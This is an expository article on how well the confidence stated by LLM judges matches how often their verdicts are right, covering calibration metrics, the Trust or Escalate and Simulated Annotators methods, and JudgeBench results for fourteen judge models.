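# Calibration of the confidence that language-model judges state

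## What a judge's stated confidence claims and how the claim is checked

A large language model (LLM) can grade text, for example by scoring a chatbot's reply to a question or picking the better of two replies. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, or judge for short, and its decision ("reply A is better", "this summary is faithful to its source") is called its verdict. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter training data and choose among drafts of an answer, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive.

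The verdicts of language-model judges are often wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a mistake. The weakest judge matched the answer key on 64.5% of the pairs and the strongest on 96.4%, while random guessing would match about half. Someone who sees only the weakest judge's verdicts cannot tell which ones are wrong. Many experimenters therefore ask the judge to write a number beside each verdict for how sure it is. This number is the judge's stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence. Calibration is how closely these numbers match the share of verdicts that are right. When a calibrated judge puts verdicts at 80%, about 80% of them are right.

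In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every report had results on dozens of benchmarks, but none had a calibration figure, so anyone who wants to rely on a judge's confidence has to measure its calibration themselves.

### Why a user wants the number

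An obvious use of a judge's stated confidence is to separate verdicts that can be accepted from those that are doubtful. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that automatically accepts high-confidence verdicts and flags the rest for a person to check. When the verdicts are used to filter data, the user can discard the doubtful ones instead. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a scheme that sends doubtful cases to a stronger, more expensive judge.

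In Jung and colleagues' formal version of the rule, the system returns the judge's verdict on a case x if the judge's confidence c(x) is at least some threshold λ, and otherwise returns nothing. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the aim is for a human to agree with at least 1 − α of the returned verdicts. To find λ, they take a small set of cases with human labels, start from a threshold close to 1, and lower it as long as a cautious upper estimate of the error rate stays below α.

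Under this procedure, a confidence of 0.9 need not mean that the verdict has a 90% chance of being right. Confidence only has to be generally higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones, because the labelled cases show how accurate the verdicts are at a given confidence. This use depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, whatever its level. A user without labelled cases is worse off because they have to take "90%" literally, so they also need calibration, which is how closely the level of confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. A judge can be well calibrated and discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

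### Pairwise verdicts, pointwise verdicts and a prompt

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs and chooses one. In pointwise judging, it sees one output and rates it, on a scale or with a label such as "faithful" or "unfaithful". The format can greatly affect how often the judge separates two outputs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gave one GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of replies in both formats. When the judge scored replies one at a time from 0 to 100, it gave both replies in a pair the same score in 59.8% of cases, because it used only about twenty different scores. When it compared the two replies directly, it called a tie in 3.9% of cases, and most of the additional decisions agreed with the reference scores.

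What a stated confidence means also depends on the format of the verdict. With two options and no ties, it makes no sense for a judge to state a confidence below 50% in its own verdict, because it should then have chosen the other option. Before checking a judge's confidence in a rating of 7 out of 10, researchers must decide whether a correct rating has to match the human rating exactly or only fall within a point of it. Pointwise labels with two values avoid this problem.

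A prompt that asks for both verdict and confidence can be very short. The one below is a reworded and cut-down version of the prompt that Tian and colleagues used for pairwise judging:

> Below are an instruction and two outputs, (a) and (b), from different chatbots. Choose the output that answers the instruction better. Reply in JSON with your choice, a number from 0 to 100 for your confidence in that choice, and your reasons.

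Language models write from left to right, so a confidence number that comes before the reasons cannot be based on them unless the model reasons before it starts its reply.

The prompt asks for confidence in a choice but does not define what would make the choice right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tried several phrasings on judges, including a score for how confident the judge is about its answer and a score for how likely the answer is to be correct. It compared their calibration using the Kuiper statistic, which does not require bins. In its question-answering experiments, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) added a note to every prompt explaining that confidence meant how likely the model thought its answer was true. The phrase "likely to be correct" makes clear that the score is a probability, but it does not specify whose judgment determines correctness.

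### Which event the number is about

Suppose a judge prefers reply A and writes 80%. That figure could be the probability of at least three different things, and it can be wrong in a different way for each.

A judge's stated confidence could be about a checkable fact, as in JudgeBench, whose pairs come from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions where one answer is correct regardless of anyone's opinion. It could be about the view of the majority of human raters, which is what Jung and colleagues mean by agreement when a case has several human labels. Or it could be about the view of one rater, such as the next customer who sees the two replies.

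A judge's stated confidence can be read as the probability that a single rater would agree with its choice or that the majority would, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer A, and a judge picks A with 70% confidence. That is the right probability for the next rater, but it is far too low for the majority, which almost certainly prefers A. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed the effect of this difference using data with 100 human votes per item. Their task was classification (does one sentence follow from another?), but the same arithmetic applies to judging. They built an artificial classifier that reported the human vote shares. It matched the majority label every time with an average confidence of about 75%, so its calibration error on the standard measure was 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier,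 which was right on 74% of the items, had an error of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the true vote shares.

Baan and colleagues conclude that one should compare confidence with the whole distribution of human votes when people disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accepts the criticism but keeps the usual measure, scoring confidence against one label drawn at random from the annotators, on the grounds that this is what users encounter in practice. That seems reasonable if the user will consult one person, but it would be wrong for a leaderboard built on majority votes.

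*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the choice of event changes the result. Seven models gave pointwise yes-or-no verdicts on whether each of 3,000 tweets contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. In half of the task designs, they also gave a confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers scored the same confidences against four different events, using the expected calibration error (defined below; 0 is perfect). The error was between 0.074 and 0.096 when the event was that the model would give the same label on another run, and between 0.050 and 0.059 when it was that the model would give the same label under a different task design. It rose to 0.160 for offensive language and 0.111 for hate speech when the event was agreement with the human majority, and to 0.218 and 0.163 when it was agreement with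 a single human annotator. The confidences thus predicted the models' own labels fairly well, but human labels considerably less well. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a confidence score can't be interpreted without specifying the event it is meant to predict.

A judge's accuracy and calibration also depend on which event its confidence refers to. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with expert human preferences on 84.1% of the pairs in MT-Bench (a set of chatbot conversations) where the humans had a preference, and with the answer key on 66.4% of JudgeBench. If it had stated 84% confidence in every verdict, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated on MT-Bench and about 18 points overconfident on JudgeBench. A claim that a judge is calibrated should therefore specify the event and the set of cases.

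### Stated confidence, repeated votes and token probabilities

Tian and colleagues compare asking a judge for its confidence with two other ways of obtaining it, and most experiments on the subject use some version of these three.

Stated confidence is the number the judge writes. Tian and colleagues collect it at temperature 0, which means the model always picks the most likely next word instead of choosing with some randomness.

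Sampling agreement, also called self-consistency or vote share, measures confidence without asking the judge to state a number. The experimenter runs the judge M times on the same case, with some randomness, and takes the fraction of the results V₁ to V_M that match the verdict V. If ten runs at temperature 0.7 give eight votes for A and two for B, the verdict is A with 80% confidence.

Token-probability confidence comes from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it assigns a score to every candidate. If the verdict is a single token, A or B, with scores l_A and l_B, then

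p(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B)),

and the confidence is p(A) or p(B), whichever is larger. Many commercial providers do not release these figures. Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their own study for that reason, though stated confidence, which needs nothing but the text of the reply, would still have been open to them.

Stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. In the GPT-5 experiment mentioned above, Landesberg asked the judge for the probability that A beats B and also read off the token probabilities. Asking for this probability is clearer than asking for confidence in a choice, because the question specifies the event, and an answer of 30% means verdict B at 70%. The average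 calibration error was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. The experiment covered one judge on one set of pairs, so it does not settle which signal is better in general.

A weakness of stated confidence is that asking for it can change the judge's labels, and the way the question is asked can change the confidence. In the tweet experiment of Reiter and colleagues, requesting a confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1 point. Presenting the tweets six at a time instead of singly lowered the average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, although the tweets themselves were the same and no harder to label.

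Sampling agreement measures how repeatable a verdict is, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that the verdict is right. If a judge writes its verdict without reasoning first, sampling it at temperature 1 is a slow way to estimate its token probability. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a token probability of 70% becomes an expected vote share of about 77% at temperature 0.7 and approaches 100% as T goes to 0. The chance that the verdict is right stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of judges that score student essays, found that the chosen temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

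If a case has one right answer and a judge's repeated runs disagree, some of them must be wrong. When ten runs split six to four, at least four are wrong, and a run picked at random is right with probability at most 0.6. Unanimous runs can also be wrong, since they may all share the same blind spot. A judge that always picks whichever reply comes first, an extreme case described by Norman and colleagues, would repeat itself perfectly.

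Some real judges partly behave this way. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in that study, 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition. It also had the worst position bias. When pairs were shown in both orders, its choices split about 69 to 31 between the two slots, whereas a judge unaffected by position would choose each slot half the time. It was also the weakest judge on JudgeBench by raw accuracy, at 64.5%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pointwise ratings. Over three repeated ratings, LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores correlated less with human ratings and were further from them on average. More runs do not correct this sort of error; they only make a biased estimate more precise (*LLM Judges as Raters*).

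A vote share of 100% is no more a "probability of being correct" than a number the judge writes down. Sampling agreement can still be useful, but experiments are needed to show whether it tracks errors better than stated confidence does, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

### Scoring one hundred verdicts

Checking the claim requires each verdict's stated confidence and a 1 or 0 for whether the verdict was right about the chosen event. An invented example can define all the usual measures. A judge gives 100 pairwise verdicts. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. It states 70% on the other 40, and 26 of those are right.

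The judge is right 71 times out of 100, and its average confidence is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%, so it is overconfident by 11 points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence in eleven models, mostly on question answering. The models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

A reliability diagram shows the confidence levels at which a judge is miscalibrated. It plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of verdicts that are right on the vertical axis. The example has two points, one at 90% confidence and 75% right, the other at 70% confidence and 65% right. If the judge were perfectly calibrated, both would lie on the diagonal. Both lie below it, which means the judge is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

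Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one figure. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. Here the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

ECE equals the overall overconfidence here only because both groups err in the same direction. If 34 of the 40 verdicts at 70% had been right instead of 26, that group would be underconfident by 15 points while the other stayed overconfident by 15. ECE would be 0.15, but overall overconfidence would be only 3 points. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all 100 of those verdicts into a single bin would reduce it from 0.15 to 0.03. Xiong and colleagues found that models answering questions mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples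 of five, so most of ten equal-width bins would be nearly empty. Michael and colleagues used a separate bin for answers at exactly 100%.

Small samples also inflate ECE. It averages the absolute values of the gaps, so chance deviations that could otherwise cancel add up. A perfectly calibrated judge that stated these same confidences on 100 verdicts would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average.

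The Brier score doesn't need bins. For each verdict one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages over all verdicts, so lower is better. A right verdict at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. In the example:

(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.09 + 14 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.218.

Squaring the error makes the expected penalty lowest when the judge states the true probability that its verdict is right. If that probability is p and the judge states q, the expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Once the verdict is fixed, the judge can change only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, which expected calibration error (ECE) is not. Some researchers use proper scoring rules as rewards in training.

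AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. With 71 right and 29 wrong verdicts, there are 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 630 pairs, the wrong one does in 390, and 1,039 are ties, so AUROC is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56. A value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which verdicts are wrong, and 1 means it separates them completely. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every confidence does not change AUROC.

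This judge can be compared with a second one that gives the same verdicts but states 71% confidence in each. The second judge's reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. The original judge can also be compared with a corrected version of itself, in which 75% replaces 90% and 65% replaces 70%. A correction of this kind, fitted on labelled verdicts, is called a recalibration map.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
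|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 70% | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| Always states 71% | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| States 75% or 65% after correction | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.56 |

The judge that always writes 71% has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but its confidence is useless for triage. Every verdict has the same confidence, so any threshold accepts all of them or none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The original judge is overconfident, but its confidence still helps with triage. If a user keeps the 60 verdicts at 90% and sends the other 40 to a person, accuracy on the kept verdicts is 75%, compared with 71% for all 100. The stated 90% overstates that accuracy, but the correction fixes this without changing the ranking.

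A judge can therefore have a low ECE without its confidence tracking its errors. Its confidence may not vary at all, and a method that lowers ECE may do so by pulling every stated confidence towards the judge's average accuracy. The Brier score does reflect discrimination, but only slightly when discrimination is weak. The constant and corrected judges' scores differ by 0.0024, which would be easy to miss in a table of results. That difference could also be due to chance, since with groups of 60 and 40 verdicts, the gap between 75% and 65% correct is about one standard error. Showing that a judge's confidence can identify its mistakes requires reporting AUROC or a similar measure alongside the calibration error, on many more than 100 verdicts.

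## GPT-4's stated confidence and its agreement with human raters

In July 2024, Jung and colleagues released *Trust or Escalate*, an early measurement of how well judges' confidence matches human opinion. The judges compared texts with no answer key, so the researchers counted a verdict as right when it matched the choice of most human annotators.

"Trust or Escalate" tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B, a small open model, as judges. The judges compared pairs of outputs from AlpacaEval (chatbot replies to general instructions) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts), excluding ties. For each verdict, the study recorded the token probability and the confidence the judge stated when asked. It also tested its own measure, Simulated Annotators, which averages the judge's probabilities over several prompts.

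| Judge | Confidence measure | AlpacaEval: agreement | ECE | AUROC | TL;DR: agreement | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated | 72.4% | 0.215 | 0.550 | 76.0% | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 | 76.0% | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 | 78.8% | 0.039 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Stated | 64.4% | 0.306 | 0.505 | 66.7% | 0.211 | 0.607 |
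| GPT-3.5-turbo | Token probability | 64.4% | 0.293 | 0.581 | 66.7% | 0.228 | 0.653 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 69.4% | 0.058 | 0.632 | 72.5% | 0.043 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated | 61.8% | 0.414 | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.335 | 0.578 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 61.8% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 66.1% | 0.306 | 0.613 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated Annotators | 68.4% | 0.075 | 0.632 | 69.6% | 0.103 | 0.654 |

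Jung and colleagues conclude that stated confidence and token probability both overestimate human agreement, even for GPT-4-turbo. On AlpacaEval, the human majority agreed with 72.4% of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts, while its stated confidence averaged about 94%, assuming it was too high in every bin. No bin in the corresponding reliability diagram exceeds 76% agreement.

Overconfidence alone cannot explain Mistral-7B's ECE of 0.414. A judge that is right 61.8% of the time, as Mistral-7B was, and never underconfident can have an ECE of at most 0.382, which it reaches by always stating 100% confidence. Mistral-7B must therefore also have stated confidence that was too low for some groups of verdicts.

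For GPT-4-turbo, the two standard confidence measures, token probability and stated confidence, have almost the same ECE but differ a lot in discrimination. On TL;DR, token probability has an AUROC of 0.731 and stated confidence has 0.548, barely better than chance. The token probabilities therefore contained information about human agreement that was mostly missing from the stated confidence.

### Simulated Annotators

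Simulated Annotators starts from a few comparisons that human annotators have already made. With the settings used for the table, it works as follows:

1. Take five pairs that one annotator has judged and put them in the prompt with that annotator's choices.
2. Ask the model to predict the same annotator's verdict on a new pair, and read off its probabilities for A and B.
3. Repeat this with examples from four other annotators.
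4. Average the five probabilities for each option. The option with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

For N annotators this gives

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from annotator j).

Suppose the five simulated annotators assign A probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.70. The verdict is A with a confidence of 0.73, the mean of the five. Counting verdicts would have given 0.80, because four of the five favor A. Jung and colleagues call their measure an agreement ratio, but because it averages probabilities, it also falls when each simulated annotator is unsure.

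For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.215 with stated confidence to 0.095 with the new confidence measure, which also better separated good verdicts from bad ones. Agreement with human raters rose from 51% in the lowest confidence bin to 89% in the highest.

When the judge answers without reasoning, resampling one fixed prompt gives a vote share that mostly reflects its token probability, which had an ECE of 0.217 here. Simulated Annotators instead varies the examples in the prompt, so confidence also drops when the verdict depends on which examples are included.

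Jung and colleagues tried something closer to resampling with Mistral-7B, having it write 20 chains of reasoning per pair and averaging the resulting verdict probabilities. On AlpacaEval this gave an ECE of 0.292 and an AUROC of 0.527, against 0.075 and 0.632 for Simulated Annotators. On TL;DR the ECEs were again far apart (0.275 against 0.103), but the AUROCs were close (0.637 against 0.654). They did not test a plain vote share.

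A control experiment with GPT-4-turbo gives reason to doubt that the method works mainly by imitating people with different tastes, as its name suggests. Jung and colleagues kept the example pairs but replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips. ECE still fell to 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR, about 85% and 74% of the improvement over stated confidence that the real choices gave. Contradictory examples may make a model less sure of everything, which helps any overconfident judge. The real choices added something, mainly on TL;DR, where AUROC was 0.755 with them and 0.734 with coin flips. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that simulating diverse preferences helps. That may be right, but the contribution looks small, and they give no margins of error for these figures.

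In a test on chatbot conversations, the target was 85% agreement with human raters. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts at a confidence of 85% or more met this target in 0.1% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full cascade of weaker and stronger judges met it in 91% of the splits and returned verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs.

### A pair on which raters split 70 to 30

The right confidence that a judge agrees with the majority of raters depends on how many raters vote. Suppose again that 70% of a large population prefers A and a judge picks A every time it runs. Its sampling agreement is 1.0, but the right confidence that it agrees with one random rater is 0.7. For a panel of randomly chosen raters, the binomial distribution gives the chance that most of them prefer A. The last column shows how far off a judge would be if it stated 95%.

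| Source of the label | Chance that the label is A | A stated 95% is |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 70% | 25 points too high |
| Majority of 3 raters | 78% | 17 points too high |
| Majority of 5 raters | 84% | 11 points too high |
| Majority of 25 raters | 98% | 3 points too low |

Neither 0.7 nor 1.0 is the right confidence for any of the three panels. A confidence of 1.0 would be correct for a vote of the whole population, but only because this judge happens to pick the reply that most people prefer.

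A confidence of 0.7 can also come from ignorance. A judge may expect all raters to agree, for instance because one reply contains an error that any rater would spot, but be only 70% sure which reply contains it. In that case, 0.7 is the right confidence for agreement with one rater or with a panel of any size. A user cannot tell from the number alone whether people disagree or the judge doesn't know.

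Simulated Annotators prompts the model for one annotator's verdict but is scored against the majority's. If 70% of people prefer the same answer in a pair, a perfect simulation of individuals would give 0.7 and be underconfident by about 14 points against a panel of five. ECE would penalise it for the same reason it penalises the artificial classifier of Baan and colleagues. The low ECE of Simulated Annotators therefore does not show that it reproduces how people split.

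Baan and colleagues propose measuring that directly for each item. Their distribution calibration error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the human vote shares. With two options, this equals the gap between the predicted and actual shares for option A, so a prediction of 0.95 when 70% of raters chose A has an error of 0.25.

One of the two kinds of error can fall much more than the other. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same factor on the log scale, to an ordinary text classifier rather than a judge. Its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items had near-perfect predictions than before. Most of the improvement in ECE came from errors that cancelled out within bins.

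### Whether judges are overconfident on disputed pairs

Jung and colleagues argue that a judge can be as accurate as a single human annotator and still overestimate how often the majority will agree with it. However, the apparent overconfidence could come from the labels. Imagine a judge that knows which answer the population prefers on every pair and honestly states about 95% confidence. If the population split 70 to 30 on every pair and three raters labelled each one, this judge would match only 78% of the majority labels. It would look overconfident by 17 points, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5 because only chance in the selection of raters would determine which of its verdicts counted as right. GPT-4-turbo's results are close to this pattern, so they cannot by themselves rule out this explanation.

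The objection that panels are noisy is less convincing for the weaker judges. GPT-4-turbo with Simulated Annotators matched 73.4% of the AlpacaEval labels, so a judge that always chose the response most people prefer should match at least about that many. Mistral-7B without Simulated Annotators matched only 61.8%, so it must have chosen the less popular response on at least about 12% of the pairs, and noise in the panels can't explain those choices.

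A better test needs many votes per item and a question that specifies which event the confidence refers to. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, ran such a test with a GPT-5.6 model on 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI. Each pair has labels from 100 people, who decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge had to predict how the annotators split among the three labels, so predicting disagreement could be correct. Its predictions differed from the actual split by about three times as much as two random halves of the annotators differ from each other. Its stated confidence still averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not track the size of the error.

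Here the judge was confident but wrong about the annotators' disagreement, and neither small panels nor a vague question can explain the error. But the result comes from one judge and one prompt, and the labels concern logical relations between sentences, not preferences. ChaosNLI also uses items selected because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so ordinary data may be easier.

In a second experiment, Lail gave the same model verbal descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict 100 rolls of each. The model's average stated confidence was 90.9 when the description omitted how the die was weighted, and 0.4 when the description gave only weak information. Its predictions were equally bad in both cases. The confidence numbers don't seem to represent any probability, though a different wording of the question might have produced more sensible ones.

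An annotator's own doubt is not the same as disagreement among annotators, but it has a similar effect on agreement with the judge. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was closer to a reference story and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The judge chose 5 for most cases. Among these, it agreed with 97.0% of the choices that humans also made with a confidence of 5, but it agreed much less often when the humans were unsure. Its top score thus covered both clear and doubtful cases. When the judge's confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with the humans no more often than chance.

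Some measures of a judge's uncertainty weakly track human disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on comparisons where the cascade had returned a verdict, and 82% did where it had abstained. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's probabilities over possible scores with the spread of human judgments. On 961 chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench, the correlation was weak in all settings except one, which showed no correlation. On 1,000 rated replies from another dataset, it was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

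Judges seem to be overconfident about disputed items, and ambiguity about what counts as "right" explains only part of this. For GPT-4-turbo, the size of that part is unclear because the labels it was compared with came from small panels.

The distinction also affects which items are worth sending to people. More labels can reduce the uncertainty that comes from a judge's lack of knowledge, but not the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among people. On ChaosNLI, Lail estimated the two separately and escalated the items with the most estimated uncertainty of the first kind. This removed 83% more error than escalating the same number of items with the highest total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, escalating the items with the fewest labels so far, did about as well.

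### Later results on preference pairs

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by defining the target as the share of raters who prefer reply B. It reports the mean squared error of several confidence measures against that share for 1,000 pairs of replies. The judges were two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Confidence measure | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
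|---|---|---|
| Stated, without reasoning | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Stated, after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Share of 10 sampled verdicts | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.178 |

Both judges had the lowest error when they stated their confidence after reasoning. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 30 made little difference, as expected if extra runs only give a more precise measure of the judge's repeatability. Even the lowest error, 0.107, is large, since it corresponds to a typical miss of about 33 percentage points.

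Li and colleagues simulated the raters in this comparison by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair ten times while playing randomly chosen personas. They tested their own fine-tuned judges on human data, but only for agreement with the majority of three annotators. The measures could well rank differently on human vote shares.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. A judge that gives B a 70% chance should give it 70% again when B comes first. If the two probabilities differ widely, at least one must be badly wrong, whatever the raters think. When Qwen-2.5-7B stated its confidence without reasoning, the two probabilities differed by 35 points on average, and the model kept the same verdict on only 49.6% of the pairs. After reasoning, the difference was still 31 points.

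Simulated Annotators also proved less dependable than the first results suggested. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the test with GPT-4 on Jung and colleagues' data and on 500 further AlpacaEval examples. Agreement with human raters did not always rise from one confidence bin to the next, whether confidence was measured by token probability or by Simulated Annotators. A user who raises the confidence threshold may therefore get verdicts that agree less with human raters.

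Jin and colleagues' remedy keeps the simulated annotators but replaces the plain average with a small neural network. They run the judge with many different subsets of the example annotations and feed the resulting probabilities to the network, which learns from human labels to rank verdicts that people agreed with above those they rejected. They report that this ordering was more accurate and that the thresholding procedure met its agreement targets more often. The method needs access to token probabilities and many runs of the judge for each new pair, so it loses the main advantage of stated confidence, which takes only one reply.

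## Stated confidence, repeated votes and token probabilities on JudgeBench

When labels come from human preferences, it is hard to tell whether a judge is overconfident or the raters are noisy. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by using an answer key to compare stated confidence, repeated votes and token probabilities on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. They posted the study in August 2025 and tested fourteen judge models from 2024 and 2025.

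### The 350 pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, graded the answers automatically, and dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. GPT-4o-mini also checked the grading, to exclude answers marked wrong only because of their format. This left 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

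One model wrote both answers in each pair, so differences in style give a judge little help. The pairs are also hard by design, because a model that answers inconsistently will probably struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. They are especially hard for the model that wrote them. Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and that model's accuracy as a judge was 44.8% on its own pairs, compared with 64.3% on GPT-4o's.

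This selection affects calibration as well as accuracy. If GPT-4o is right nine times out of ten when it states 90% confidence on ordinary exam questions, the same 90% would be too high on JudgeBench, which leaves out the questions GPT-4o reliably gets right. A large calibration error on JudgeBench therefore doesn't imply an equally large one on a user's own data, least of all for GPT-4o.

### Fourteen judges and three measures

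Tian and colleagues took stated confidence from one run of each judge at temperature 0. They took the majority vote from ten runs at temperature 0.7, without asking for a score. They also report results based on token probabilities for eight of the judges. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy, one run | ECE, stated | Accuracy, ten votes | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
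|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.43 | 11.78 | 78.86 | 13.00 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.86 | 12.07 | 85.43 | 7.17 | 6.84 |
| o3-mini | 74.29 | 15.97 | 76.00 | 18.49 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.71 | 27.26 | 67.71 | 18.06 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.29 | 17.98 | 64.29 | 34.51 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.14 | 26.39 | 63.14 | 34.91 | 34.46 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.71 | 31.02 | 71.71 | 15.14 | – |
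| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.71 | 32.70 | 56.00 | 42.31 | 42.56 |
| GPT-4o | 49.71 | 39.25 | 49.71 | 47.09 | 45.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.71 | 36.21 | 50.57 | 47.89 | 50.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.00 | 47.37 | 42.86 | 54.31 | 53.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.43 | 30.49 | 52.57 | 14.43 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.86 | 57.03 | 28.29 | 67.43 | 66.05 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.29 | 74.22 | 19.43 | 68.89 | 64.63 |

Stated confidence has a lower ECE than the votes for nine of the fourteen judges, and a lower ECE than token probability for six of eight. Some of these differences are too small to matter. Accuracy on 350 pairs has a standard error of two to three points, so the 1.2-point advantage of stated confidence for Qwen3 could easily be chance.

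Judges differ in ECE mostly because they differ in accuracy; their stated confidence hardly varies. If each judge was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, thirteen of the fourteen judges stated between 82% and 95% confidence on average, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average confidence was about 70%. Mistral-Nemo was the least accurate judge and the most confident, averaging about 95%.

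Stated confidence and votes can be compared most directly for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, because each model's accuracy is the same under both methods. Claude's verdicts were right 64% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 82% and its vote share about 99%. Claude nearly always gave the same verdict in all ten runs, so its vote share was close to 100% whether the verdict was right or wrong.

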